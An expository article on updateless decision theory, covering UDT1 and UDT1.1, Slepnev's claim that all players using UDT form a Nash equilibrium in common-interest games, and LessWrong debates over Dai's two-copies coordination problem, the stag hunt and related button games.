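# Updateless decision theory as a Nash equilibrium

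## Updateless decision theory, Nash equilibrium, and the claim that connects them

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and contributors to the online forum LessWrong have since developed. An agent that follows UDT compares plans that assign an action to each possible observation, rather than comparing single actions. It finds the plan with the highest expected utility, judged before any observation, and takes the action that plan assigns to what it has observed. In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what several players do, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. In 2018 Vladimir Slepnev claimed on LessWrong that if all the players of a game have the same utility function, it is a Nash equilibrium for them all to follow UDT, and this equilibrium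 gives them the highest expected utility they could have.

The claim and its proof are short. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a player, because Dai designed UDT for problems in which an agent may have several copies, be simulated, or forget what it has done.

### Policies and ex ante expected utility

A small problem from LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* is enough to introduce most of the terms. An experimenter flips a coin, shows an agent the result and lets the agent choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates the same agent seeing the other side of the coin, and pays nothing if the simulated choice differs from the real one.

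A policy is a mapping from each possible observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent in this problem can observe heads or tails and can answer "10" or "20", so it has four deterministic policies. With $k$ possible observations and $m$ actions, there are $m^k$. The ex ante expected utility of a policy is its expected utility under the prior, which is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it takes any observation into account. If one dollar counts as one unit of utility, always answering "10" has an ex ante expected utility of 10, always answering "20" has 20, and the two policies that give different answers on heads and tails have 0. An optimal policy is one with the highest ex ante expected utility, which here is always answering "20".

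Under the two best-known decision theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent updates its probabilities on what it has seen and then picks the action that looks best by the updated probabilities. A CDT agent considers only what the action causes, while an EDT agent considers everything the action is evidence for. In most everyday problems, an updating agent does the same thing as an agent that sticks to the best policy. They can act differently when somebody treats the agent according to what it would do in a situation other than the one it is in, because an action that loses money in the current situation may then be part of the policy that makes the most money overall. An updating agent facing such a problem would gladly commit beforehand to a policy that it will later refuse to carry out. The LessWrong article presents UDT as a remedy for that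 inconsistency.

### UDT1 and UDT1.1

In his original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai described the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that calls the agent as a subroutine. The agent receives an input containing all its memories and sense data, and returns an output. Every call of the agent with that input returns the same output, as does every call of a logically equivalent program with that input, so the agent's choice has effects wherever the world contains such a call. An accurate simulation of the agent is one such call, so its answer depends on the agent's choice.

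Dai later revised the theory, so that it now exists in two versions, and McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote both out as formulas. Let $x$ be the input that the agent receives, $y$ a possible output, $E$ a possible history of all the programs that the agent cares about, and $U(E)$ the utility of that history. The agent also needs what Dai called a mathematical intuition, a function $M$ that returns the probability $M(x,y,E)$ that $E$ would be the history if the agent returned $y$ on input $x$. An agent that follows UDT1, the original version, computes for every output

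$$EU_x(y)=\sum_{E} M(x,y,E)\,U(E)$$

and returns the output for which this is highest. For UDT1.1, the revised version, the function $M$ takes a complete input-output mapping $f$ in place of a single input and output. The agent computes for every mapping

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

finds the mapping $f^*$ for which this is highest, and only then looks at its input $x$ and returns $f^*(x)$. The mapping $f$ is a policy, so a UDT1.1 agent chooses an optimal policy and looks up its action there. A UDT1 agent chooses an action for the one observation it has received.

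Both versions are updateless because neither formula has the agent discard the worlds that $x$ has ruled out. Dai pointed out that an agent may ignore programs that never call it with input $x$ and do not depend on its output in any other way, since its choice does not affect them, but that it need not set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

The two versions can give different answers in the coin problem. Suppose that a UDT1 agent sees heads, and that its function $M$ gives probability $q$ to its answering "10" on tails, whatever it answers on heads. Then "10" has expected utility $10q$ and "20" has expected utility $20(1-q)$, so the agent answers "10" whenever $q$ is above two thirds. If it reasons the same way on seeing tails, it gets $10 when it could have had $20. If $M$ instead made the two answers certain to agree, the agent would answer "20". UDT1 does not specify which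 of these functions the agent has, and McAllister remarks that Dai never specified how the mathematical intuition works. The UDT1.1 agent compares the four possible pairs of answers, which have expected utilities 10, 20, 0 and 0, and so answers "20" on both heads and tails.

In the 2010 post that introduced UDT1.1, Dai explained that he had assumed optimising each output would somehow optimise the whole strategy, because UDT1 accounts for the logical correlations between different instances of the agent. He then found an apparent counterexample.

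Slepnev prefers a version of both theories in which the agent relies on proofs instead of intuition, which Dai's agent uses. His UDT1 agent, on observing $x$, searches for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that observe $x$ take this action, I get this utility". In the coin problem it finds no helpful ones, because the utility also depends on what the agent does on the other side of the coin. His UDT1.1 agent searches for provable statements about complete mappings, and "if all my instances answer 20 on either side, I get 20" is easy to prove.

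### Slepnev's claim

In a common-interest game, all players agree on the utility of each outcome. Slepnev asserted in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that in any such game "everyone using UDT" is a Nash equilibrium that gives everyone their highest possible expected utility. He concluded that a player can therefore use UDT unilaterally, without assuming that the others use it.

Dai listed three problems that the claim covers. The first is the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell the motorway exit in front of her from one she has already passed. The second, by the forum user Psy-Kosh, has people who cannot talk to one another vote on a gift to charity. The third is Dai's own counterexample to UDT1, in which two copies of an agent must coordinate from separate rooms. He excluded the prisoner's dilemma because its players assign different utilities to the same outcome. He also suggested that UDT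 reduces to ordinary expected utility maximisation in a game with a single player who forgets nothing. He was willing to go somewhat beyond games of common interest, to games in which some subset of the players can jointly secure the highest possible expected utility for each of its members, though he noted that UDT does not support that kind of decision.

In the discussion below the post, Slepnev described his formulation of UDT as non-self-referential, which he thought was new. Most formulations are self-referential because the agent has to work out the logical consequences of its own algorithm behaving in different ways, and so has to know where in the world its algorithm, or an equivalent one, is running. For years he had told people that nobody could use UDT in real life because it would require detailed theorems about other people's minds. His alternative is a rule for a player in a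 game where everyone has the same utility function. The player follows the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, and keeps to it however its beliefs change during the game. The other players don't need to resemble it. They only need to be rational and have no incentive to cheat, and nobody has such an incentive in a common-interest game.

The clause about changing beliefs is the updateless part of the rule. The word "simplest" is there to break ties. If two combinations of strategies are equally good and better than all the others, players who aim at different ones may end up with neither. A shared preference for simplicity is meant to make them choose the same one.

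A commenter objected to the word "unilaterally". If the other voters in Psy-Kosh's problem have settled on the worse answer, a lone voter may do better by joining them than by voting as UDT requires. The commenter suggested it would be more accurate to say that a player is justified in assuming that the others use UDT. Slepnev agreed, and added that he was "very unsure about this idea". The objection is sound, and it follows from the definition of Nash equilibrium, which gives each player a reason to do its part provided that the others do theirs. In the coin problem, if the answer on tails is fixed at "10", the best answer on heads is also "10".

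### The proof, and why the converse fails

Let a common-interest game have players $1,\dots,n$. Player $i$ chooses $\pi_i$ from a set $A_i$, and every player's expected utility is the same function $U(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$. Suppose that $\pi^*=(\pi^*_1,\dots,\pi^*_n)$ maximises $U$ over all combinations of choices. Take any player $i$ and any alternative $a_i$ in $A_i$, and leave the choices of all the others as they are. The result is again one of the combinations over which $\pi^*$ is the maximum, and so

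$$U(\pi^*_1,\dots,a_i,\dots,\pi^*_n)\le U(\pi^*_1,\dots,\pi^*_i,\dots,\pi^*_n).$$

Player $i$ therefore gains nothing by the change. Since this holds for every player and every alternative, $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument depends on two conditions. First, the players must share $U$; otherwise a change that lowers the total might still benefit the player who makes it. Second, when one player changes its choice and the rest do not, the new combination of choices must be among those over which $\pi^*$ is optimal. This second condition, which is easier to overlook, holds whenever the players can choose independently of one another. It fails for identical copies in identical situations, a case discussed below.

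Nothing in the proof runs backwards. The coin problem becomes a game if the agent on heads and the agent on tails count as two players, each of whom chooses an answer without influence on the other. Both receive the amount in the cell:

| | "10" on tails | "20" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| **"10" on heads** | 10 | 0 |
| **"20" on heads** | 0 | 20 |

The combination worth 20 is an equilibrium, as the proof implies. The combination worth 10 is also an equilibrium, because if either player switches alone, the payment falls from 10 to 0. If the players may randomise, there is a third equilibrium, in which each answers "10" with probability two thirds. This leaves the other player indifferent, and the expected payment is about 6.67. The gap between a bad equilibrium and the best one can be arbitrarily large. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a table of the same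 shape with 1 in one corner and an arbitrary number $\lambda$ in the opposite corner, and the players can be stuck at 1 however large $\lambda$ is.

In some common-interest games, every equilibrium is optimal. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (2025) proves that when all members of a team have the same cost function, any optimal solution is a Nash equilibrium, and that if the cost function is convex, any Nash equilibrium is also optimal. This is because a convex function has no low points other than its lowest, so if no member can lower the cost alone, it is already as low as possible. The coin game lacks this property. If the players answer "10" with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected payment is $30pq-20p-20q+20$, which is a saddle. At the lower of its two high corners, neither player can raise the payment by changing only their own probability.

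Being an equilibrium is therefore necessary for a policy to be optimal, but in general not sufficient. When a game has several equilibria, the problem of which one the players reach is called equilibrium selection. Slepnev and his commenters disagreed over whether a UDT1.1 agent solves this problem by choosing a whole policy.

### Who the players are

Slepnev's wording suggests separate people or programs, each with its own strategy, who happen to want the same thing, like the members of a committee with one agreed goal. The proof applies to such a committee unchanged, whatever each member observes, because each player's strategy can itself be a policy.

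The coin problem has only one agent, so reading it as a game requires dividing that agent into several players. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, a 2024 restatement of the theory, treats the version of the agent in each situation as a player, which gives one player per observation. If a predictor considers what the agent would do in four situations, with two actions available in each, the problem becomes a four-player game, and the predictor can attach any payoff to each of the sixteen combinations of actions. On this reading, a UDT1 agent behaves like one player who treats the other players' moves as independent of its own, while a UDT1.1 agent chooses all the moves together.

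These players have a common interest only because none of them updates, so each judges its action by the ex ante expected utility of the whole policy. If they updated on the coin, the player who saw heads would care only about what happens when it lands heads, the player who saw tails would care only about tails, and the same problem would be a game between players with different aims. This would do no harm in the coin problem, because the payment is the same either way. It matters a great deal in problems where the agent can accept a loss if the coin lands one way in exchange for a benefit if it lands the other way.

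A finer division counts each occasion of choice as a player. There are more occasions than observations when the same observation can occur more than once in a single course of events. For example, the absent-minded driver comes to several exits that look alike and does not remember how many she has passed. Game theorists call this imperfect recall, meaning that the agent forgets something it once knew, such as whether it has already faced the present choice. Tewolde and colleagues also treat an agent with several copies as a case of imperfect recall, because one copy does not know what another has just learned.

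The word "player" can mislead in this literature, because *Imperfect-Recall Games* and *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) both count the whole forgetful person as a single player. In a problem with only one person, a Nash equilibrium in this sense is an optimal policy, so Slepnev's claim would be true by definition. The claim is substantive only when each player is just a part of the agent, or when there are several agents.

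### EDT equilibrium and CDT equilibrium

The multiselves approach treats an agent as divided into parts. Its premise is that the part that chooses at one observation cannot influence the choices at other observations and must take them as given. When an observation can recur, this premise does not settle whether an agent considering a different action supposes that it would act differently every time it makes this observation, or just this once.

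An agent that reasons as EDT prescribes will suppose the former, because its choice now is evidence of how it chooses whenever things look the same. An EDT equilibrium is a policy that no one can improve by changing the action at one observation on every occasion when that observation occurs. Write $\pi_{o\to\alpha}$ for the policy that agrees with $\pi$ everywhere except at observation $o$, where it prescribes $\alpha$ (an action or a randomisation over actions). Then $\pi$ is an EDT equilibrium if

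$$U(\pi)\ge U(\pi_{o\to\alpha})\quad\text{for every observation } o \text{ and every } \alpha.$$

This is the equilibrium condition for a game with one player per observation, and the proof above covers it. In the coin problem, both "10 on either side" and "20 on either side" satisfy the condition.

An agent that reasons as CDT prescribes supposes the latter, because its present choice does not cause its choices at other times. A CDT equilibrium is a policy that no one can improve by changing the action on a single occasion while all other occasions follow the policy, or, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) has it, by deviating "just this one time". The exact definition has to allow for the fact that the agent does not know which occasion it is on. For each action $a$ at observation $o$, Tewolde and colleagues form the sum

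$$V(a)=\sum_{h} P(h\mid\pi)\,U(\pi\mid ha),$$

in which $h$ runs over the occasions on which $o$ occurs, $P(h\mid\pi)$ is the probability that the agent reaches that occasion, and $U(\pi\mid ha)$ is its expected utility if it takes $a$ there and keeps to $\pi$ afterwards. The policy is a CDT equilibrium if, at every observation, it gives positive probability only to actions for which $V(a)$ is highest. Weighting each occasion by how often it is to be expected is the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule from the debate on how to reason about one's own location in the world.

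In a version of the driver's problem from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, a policy can be a CDT equilibrium without being an EDT equilibrium. The driver passes up to three exits that she cannot distinguish. She gets 6 if she continues twice and then leaves at the last exit, and 0 otherwise. If she continues with probability $c$ each time, her expected utility is $6c^2(1-c)$. The policy of always leaving is worth 0. If she deviated from it by continuing just once, she would leave at the second exit and still get 0, so the policy is a CDT equilibrium. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because continuing with probability one half at every exit is worth 0.75. The optimal policy has $c=2/3$ and is worth about 0.89.

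Suppose the occasions in this example are separate players, one at each of the three exits, and each player knows which exit it is at. If they all follow the optimal policy of continuing with probability 2/3, the player at the first exit could raise the utility from 0.89 to 1.33 by continuing for certain. The optimal policy is therefore not an equilibrium among these players. It is optimal only among policies that treat all three exits alike, and a change at one exit alone leads outside that set, which is the gap in the argument mentioned earlier. If the player does not know which exit it has reached, however, $V(\text{continue})$ and $V(\text{leave})$ are both 8/3 under the optimal policy. The driver then gains nothing by deviating at a single exit, so the policy is a CDT equilibrium.

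That result is general. The sum $V(a)$ equals the rate at which ex ante expected utility rises as the agent puts a little more probability on $a$ at every occurrence of the observation. If some action had a higher $V$ than one the agent uses, shifting a little probability from the second to the first at every occurrence would raise expected utility, so the policy would not be optimal. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the full proof of Oesterheld and Conitzer's result that every optimal policy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Jessica Taylor had already set out the link from optimal policies to CDT equilibria, for UDT, in the post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, which Slepnev's commenters noticed was close to his own.

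Some conditions in the chain become equivalent in special cases. If no observation can occur twice in one course of events, changing the action every time an observation occurs is the same as changing it just once, so EDT and CDT equilibria coincide. If the problem has only one observation, changing the action at that observation changes the whole policy, so an EDT equilibrium is an optimal policy. Any failure in the coin problem is therefore a failure to coordinate between different observations, whereas the driver who always leaves fails to coordinate her actions across occurrences of the same observation.

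### Forerunners in economics

Economists modeled a single agent as several players long before UDT. In 1955 Robert Strotz described a person whose preferences change over time as a series of selves, each of whom must plan around what later selves will do. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) traces the multiselves approach to Strotz and to the "agent form" of a game, which Harold Kuhn introduced in 1953. Unlike Strotz's selves, who want different things, the versions of a UDT agent agree on everything.

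Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, gave the device its standard form, the agent normal form. A separate agent chooses at each set of decision points that the player cannot tell apart, and all of a player's agents receive that player's payoff. The agent normal form of a single-player game is therefore a common-interest game with one player per observation.

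Selten wanted to rule out equilibria that depend on choices no one would actually make when the time came, but UDT can allow them. Suppose Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, though doing so would also harm her. If Bob believes her, he does not steal, and neither has a reason to change strategy, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Standard game theory still rejects this equilibrium because, once Bob has stolen, Alice would do better to let the matter drop. According to the LessWrong article, a UDT agent in Alice's place may carry out the threat, provided that Bob seldom steals from people who would, because she judges the policy from the start and rarely has to act on it. Plain Nash equilibrium also compares strategies from the start of the game, so it suits UDT better than the later refinements, in which each player must reconsider at every turn.

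The idea of using one player per occasion came from the driver's problem itself, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. They found that the policy that was best at the outset no longer looked best to the driver once she stood at an exit, though she had learned nothing new. As one way out, they proposed treating her as controlling only her present action and taking her other actions as given. Robert Aumann and two co-authors defended that view. In the same year, Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents who choose independently on her behalf. Lambert and colleagues later generalised the idea to games with several forgetful players. They caution that such equilibria suit an agent that can control only its immediate action, and are less relevant to one that can settle its later actions in advance. An agent that follows UDT1.1 is of the second kind.

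The closest precedent for Slepnev's claim is the theory of teams, which Radner and Marschak helped found in *Team Decision Problems* (1955). As the economist Theodore Groves summarizes it, the decisions of a team's members may depend on different variables but serve one common goal, so there is no conflict of interest and no problem of incentives. The remaining problem is to find good decision rules for people who know different things. Team theorists call a set of rules person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own rule. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) compares this condition to a Nash equilibrium of a game with a single payoff, and notes that whatever is optimal for the team is also person-by-person optimal. If we replace members with observations, this is the simple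 form of Slepnev's result. By 1962, Radner had also shown that the person-by-person optimum is the team's optimum in one class of teams with strictly convex costs.

Dai had treated copies of a person as players seven years before he proposed UDT. In *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) imagined two copies, A and B, who must each pick option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If both pick 1, their shared original wins a television and a stereo. If both pick 2, the original wins two televisions, one of them inferior, and likes this prize less. Both picking 1 is a Nash equilibrium. Both picking 2 may be another, depending on how much the original values the prizes for picking differently, and Dai thought the copies could coordinate on the better equilibrium, in advance or implicitly. He then gave the players different interests, in a prisoner's dilemma whose players have forgotten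 which prisoner they are, and found that mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium.

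## Two copies in two rooms: a coordination problem with several equilibria

In 2010 Dai returned to the subject of two copies with a problem that UDT1 seemed to get wrong. Omega, a reliable and powerful being who appears in many decision theory thought experiments, tells you that there are now two copies of you, numbered 1 and 2, and that you are number 1. You must each choose option A or option B without talking to each other. You each get $10 if your choices differ and nothing if they are the same.

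| | Copy 2 chooses A | Copy 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 chooses A** | 0 | 10 |
| **Copy 1 chooses B** | 10 | 0 |

Every outcome pays both copies the same amount, so this is a common-interest game whether each copy cares about its own money or about the total.

Let copy 1 choose A with probability $p$ and copy 2 with probability $q$. Copy 1 then expects $10(1-q)$ from A and $10q$ from B. If $q$ is below one half, copy 1's best reply is A, and copy 2's best reply to that is B. If $q$ is above one half, copy 1 chooses B and copy 2 replies with A. If $q$ is exactly one half, copy 1 is indifferent, but one half is a best reply for copy 2 only if $p$ is also one half. The game therefore has three equilibria: (A, B) and (B, A), which pay each copy \$10, and one where both copies randomise evenly and receive \$5 each on average.

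If the copies ignore their numbers, then $p=q$ and the expected payment is $20p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 5 when they randomise evenly. To do better, they have to move in opposite directions from there. If copy 1 raises its probability of choosing A by $\varepsilon$ and copy 2 lowers its own by the same amount, the expected payment rises to $5+20\varepsilon^2$. If only one of them changes its probability, the expected payment stays at 5.

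### Why UDT1 may fail

Both copies run the same program $S$, so $S(1)$ is copy 1's choice and $S(2)$ is copy 2's. A UDT1 agent with the input "1" must work out what each of its possible outputs would imply about $S(2)$. Dai considered two possible answers and found that neither can be right.

Suppose that $S(1)=A$ implies $S(2)=A$. The problem is symmetric in the two numbers, so $S(1)=B$ implies $S(2)=B$. The agent therefore expects to receive nothing whichever option it chooses, and it does receive nothing.

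Now suppose that $S(1)=A$ implies $S(2)=B$. By symmetry, $S(1)=B$ implies $S(2)=A$, so the agent expects $10 from either option. Being indifferent, it might as well choose A. The other copy reasons the same way with the input "2" and also chooses A, so they get nothing although each expected $10.

Treating the other's choice as independent of its own does not help either copy. If both assign the same probability to the other choosing A, they have the same best reply. If that probability is one half, they are again indifferent, and any fixed rule for breaking ties between A and B makes them choose alike.

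Some readers thought the problem easy. Mitchell Porter noticed that A comes first among the letters and 1 among the numbers, guessed that his copy would notice this too, and chose A. Dai replied that he wanted to know whether an algorithm could find a good answer by considering logical correlations alone, since nobody doubted that a person could find one. Another reader rejected the appeal to symmetry because receiving "1" is not the same as receiving "2". The inputs do differ, and Porter's solution depends on that, but the definition of UDT1 doesn't specify how an agent should use the difference.

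### The repair, and what it requires

A UDT1.1 agent first ignores its number and compares the four possible mappings from numbers to choices. "A on both numbers" and "B on both numbers" pay nothing, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" pay each copy $10. In Dai's solution, the agent breaks the tie in favour of "A on 1, B on 2" and only then looks up the choice for its own number. The other copy runs the same program, so it picks the same mapping and looks up the other choice.

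The UDT1.1 agent still needs a tie-break, but it applies it to mappings instead of single outputs. If the rule is to prefer whatever comes first in the alphabet, both copies choose the same mapping and therefore output different letters, whereas the same rule applied to single outputs would make both choose A. The rule has to be fixed, because if each copy tossed its own coin to decide between the two good mappings, they would choose the same one only half the time and again average $5.

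Dai called the repair straightforward when all the agents have the same source code and the same preferences. McAllister asked what would happen if the source codes differed and Omega labelled the agents ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Two programs could represent these symbols differently and so order them differently. Readers who tried to name the obvious order of the suits disagreed. One put spades first, citing the convention in bridge and poker, and another reported 4,090 search results for the list from spades to clubs and 2,950 for the reverse. Slepnev's later rule of following the simplest of the best equilibria has the same weakness, because it works only if the players find the same equilibrium simplest.

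Scott Garrabrant made a different objection in *Functional Side Effects*, arguing that under UDT1.1, copy 1 acts as though it completely controlled copy 2's output. He thought this assumption fair in Dai's problem but not in general, since the copies might have had different utility functions, so he preferred UDT1. He suggested that the agent should keep choosing its own output but also consider how its way of choosing affects the other copy. Such an agent might decide to run the UDT1.1 procedure.

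McAllister answered that when the agent chooses the mapping, it has received its number but not yet processed it. Both copies therefore make the same choice for the same reasons, and whether to say that one controls the other is "just a matter of language". Garrabrant countered with a case in which copy 1 dies if the letters match and copy 2 dies if they differ. An agent that already knew it was copy 1 would not want to follow a mapping chosen for both, and Garrabrant said that he would randomise so that the other copy could not take advantage of him. They eventually agreed that the input consists only of what the agent has not yet processed, and that anything else it knows is part of the program that chooses. As long as the copies share one utility function, it does not matter where that boundary lies, because copy 1 wants the same mapping before and after reading its number.

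### Beliefs with which UDT1 succeeds

The formal definition McAllister wrote out leaves the mathematical intuition $M$ almost unspecified, and he used this freedom to argue that UDT1 can handle Dai's problem. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will output B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is equally certain that copy 1 will output A. Copy 1 then expects the full payment from A and nothing from B, so it outputs A. Copy 2 outputs B by the same reasoning, and both beliefs are true.

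Vladimir Nesov called this cheating, saying that McAllister had picked the strategies first and then given the agent a mathematical intuition that included them from the start. He argued that the same method could "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the right choice in any problem, or the worst possible one.

In reply, McAllister proposed three conditions on $M$, none of which mentions which outcome is good:

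- $M$ is certain which history follows from each output.
- The utility that the agent expects from the output it chooses is the utility it gets.
- If someone interfered with one copy and changed its output, leaving the other copy alone, the resulting history would be the one that $M$ gives for the changed output.

He then checked the possible functions case by case and found that exactly two meet all three conditions. One leads to (A, B) and the other to (B, A), so every agent that meets the conditions gets the money.

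These conditions amount to Nash equilibrium without randomisation. Each copy must correctly believe what the other does, treat that as fixed, and choose the best reply. The conditions guarantee success in Dai's problem because both of its equilibria without randomisation are optimal. In the coin problem of the previous section, they would also allow an agent that answers "10" on heads because it is certain that it answers "10" on tails, and vice versa. McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough in other games.

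Nesov was not satisfied even in Dai's case. Two functions remain, and nothing in the problem favours either, so he did not see how an agent could be certain of one. In his view, $M$ stands for a general algorithm that estimates the consequences of outputs in every problem, and nobody may adjust its results for a particular problem. He allowed that such an algorithm might slightly favour one function, and that this might be enough. It would be enough, because if copy 1 thinks B a little more likely than A from copy 2, and copy 2 thinks A a little more likely than B from copy 1, then copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. McAllister proposed breaking the tie between the two functions alphabetically, as UDT1.1 does between mappings.

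McAllister's example refutes the claim that every UDT1 agent must fail. But Dai was looking for a procedure that leads an agent to the good outcome without anyone arranging its beliefs in advance, and the example does not provide one.

### The stag hunt

The question of what UDT1.1 adds came up again in 2018, in the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. Abram Demski, another LessWrong contributor, objected that players who each decide on the basis of a Nash equilibrium may end up in a poor one, so Slepnev's proposal looked to him more like UDT1 than UDT1.1. In his example, the stag hunt, two hunters decide separately whether to go after a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The hunters usually have separate payoffs, but Demski said he generally imagined them sharing one utility function, because the difficulty does not come from different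 aims.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hunters share what they catch, and that a stag is worth 10 to them, two hares 4 and one hare 2:

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 10 | 2 |
| **First hunts hare** | 2 | 4 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, and so is hunting hares together, since a hunter who switches alone lowers the catch from 4 to 2. In a third equilibrium, each hunter goes after the stag with probability one fifth, and the expected catch is 3.6. A hunter who thinks the other is less than one fifth likely to go after the stag should hunt a hare. If both think so, both hunt hares, so their predictions are correct, but they get 4 instead of 10. Unlike in Dai's problem, there is no tie to break, because hunting the stag together is better than the other equilibria.

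Demski's objection applies to a player who accepts any equilibrium. Under Slepnev's rule, each player chooses an equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, so two hunters who follow it catch the stag. But if one hunter follows the rule while the other hunts hares, the first would do better by hunting hares too. Another commenter had pointed out this weakness in the word "unilaterally".

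Slepnev had said that his approach solves Dai's problem "assuming some kind of tie-breaking", and Demski asked whether that assumption was just UDT1.1 under another name. Slepnev said no, because every decision theory needs some way to break ties, including ordinary expected utility maximisation. He then changed Dai's problem slightly so that both copies prefer (A, B), say because it pays $12 each and (B, A) pays $10 each. This removes the tie, but he argued that UDT1 still cannot solve the problem, because there is no obvious proof that copy 1 gets any particular utility by choosing A. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole mappings and finds the one that pays $12 each, and so does a player who follows Slepnev's rule.

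This example is less clear if the agent relies on a mathematical intuition instead of proofs. Suppose each copy believes that the other will do the opposite of what it does. Copy 1 then expects $12 from A and $10 from B, while copy 2 expects $12 from B and $10 from A, so copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they get $12. The second case in Dai's argument no longer ends in failure, because the two options are no longer tied. The first case still does, because copies that believe they will choose alike expect nothing from either option, and a fixed tie-break makes them choose alike.

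Slepnev was mystified that later theories, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's functional decision theory, had gone back to choosing single actions, as UDT1 does. "Functional Decision Theory" does say in a footnote that in its preferred version the agent compares policies, and that this matters in some problems with several agents.

### Two games with buttons

Slepnev described two games to show that UDT1.1 "isn't about equilibrium selection". In both, Alice and Bob are in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

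In the matching game, both win $100 if both press button 1, both win $200 if both press button 2, and they win nothing if they press different buttons. The payoffs are ten times those in the coin problem, so the equilibria are the same: both press 1, both press 2, or each presses button 1 with probability two thirds and wins about $67 on average.

Alice and Bob observe the same thing, unlike the agent on heads and the agent on tails. If they run the same UDT1 program, they are two instances of it with the same input. Such an agent can prove that it gets $200 if all its instances with this input press button 2, and $100 if they all press button 1, so it presses button 2. Slepnev concluded that a game can have several equilibria and still not require UDT1.1.

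The number of equilibria in the matching game depends on what counts as a player. If each button press is a player, both pressing 1 is an equilibrium, because changing only one press reduces the payoff to zero. If each observation is a player, the game has only one player, who changes both presses at once, so pressing 1 is not an equilibrium. In the previous section's terms, pressing 1 is a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium. A UDT1 agent that searches for proofs about "all my instances" also treats both presses as a single choice, so it never has to choose between equilibria in this game.

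In the obedience game, the experimenter tells Alice and Bob which button each should press, and the two instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. Alice gains $400 by obeying if Bob obeys and $100 if he doesn't. The same is true for Bob, so the only equilibrium is for both to obey. Slepnev claimed that UDT1 cannot reach it.

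Suppose the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1. A proof-searching UDT1 agent in her place looks for a proof of a statement such as "if everyone who is told to press button 1 complies, the utility is 500". But Bob may be told to press button 2, and the assumption doesn't specify what he does in that case. The utility could be 500 or 100, so the agent can't prove a definite value to base its choice on. A UDT1.1 agent considers the mapping "press whichever button the experimenter names" and can easily prove that it yields 500 if everyone uses it. The other three mappings are worse. Doing the opposite of the instruction yields nothing, and always pressing the same button yields an average of $175 if the instructions are independent and equally likely to name either button.

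Slepnev's UDT1 agent fails in the obedience game because it searches only for proofs of exact utilities. Alice can prove that she gets at least $100 if everyone with her instruction obeys it, and at most $100 if they all disobey. An agent that compared these bounds would obey. Bounds don't help in Dai's problem, where A and B can each yield anything from 0 to 10, so his problem is better evidence than the obedience game that an agent needs to compare whole mappings.

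### Proofs, probabilities and what UDT1.1 adds

Demski did not see why the obedience game should require UDT1.1. He wrote that it is better to obey unless you think that your obeying is negatively correlated with the other player's. But even negative correlation never makes disobeying better. Let $r$ be the probability that the other player obeys if you do, and $s$ the probability that the other player obeys if you do not. Obeying has an expected value of $100+400r$, which is at least 100, and disobeying has an expected value of $100s$, which is at most 100. A UDT1 agent that uses probabilities will therefore obey unless it is certain that the other player does the opposite of what it does, in which case it is indifferent.

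Demski agreed that UDT1 may well succeed in the matching game, but he thought this would be because of an assumption about how the players' actions are correlated. UDT1 has no mechanism that would make an agent systematically believe in such correlations, and he suspected that a firm guarantee of success requires UDT1.1.

At this point Slepnev saw that they had been discussing different versions of both theories. Demski had in mind agents with a mathematical intuition, which assign probabilities to what the other player does, and Slepnev agents that search for proofs. Slepnev preferred the proof-search setting because it separates what is known about the theories from what people hope they would do. Both settings have difficulties. The agent's program is deterministic, so it is logically impossible for it to return any output but one, yet the agent has to consider what would follow if it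 returned another. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions counterpossibles and discuss two attempts to formalize reasoning about them, one using proof search and the other using graphical models.

Much of the dispute comes down to this difference. A proof-searching UDT1 agent may find no useful statement at all, as in the obedience game. Searching for statements about whole mappings then lets it reach an equilibrium that it could not reach before, which is how Slepnev described the contribution of UDT1.1. An agent with a mathematical intuition always arrives at some expected utility for each output, but its beliefs may lead it to a bad choice, so UDT1.1 looks to Demski like a way of getting the best equilibrium instead of a worse one. Slepnev accepted that the distinction might become less clear with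 a mathematical intuition, and said the only way to know was to formalise it.

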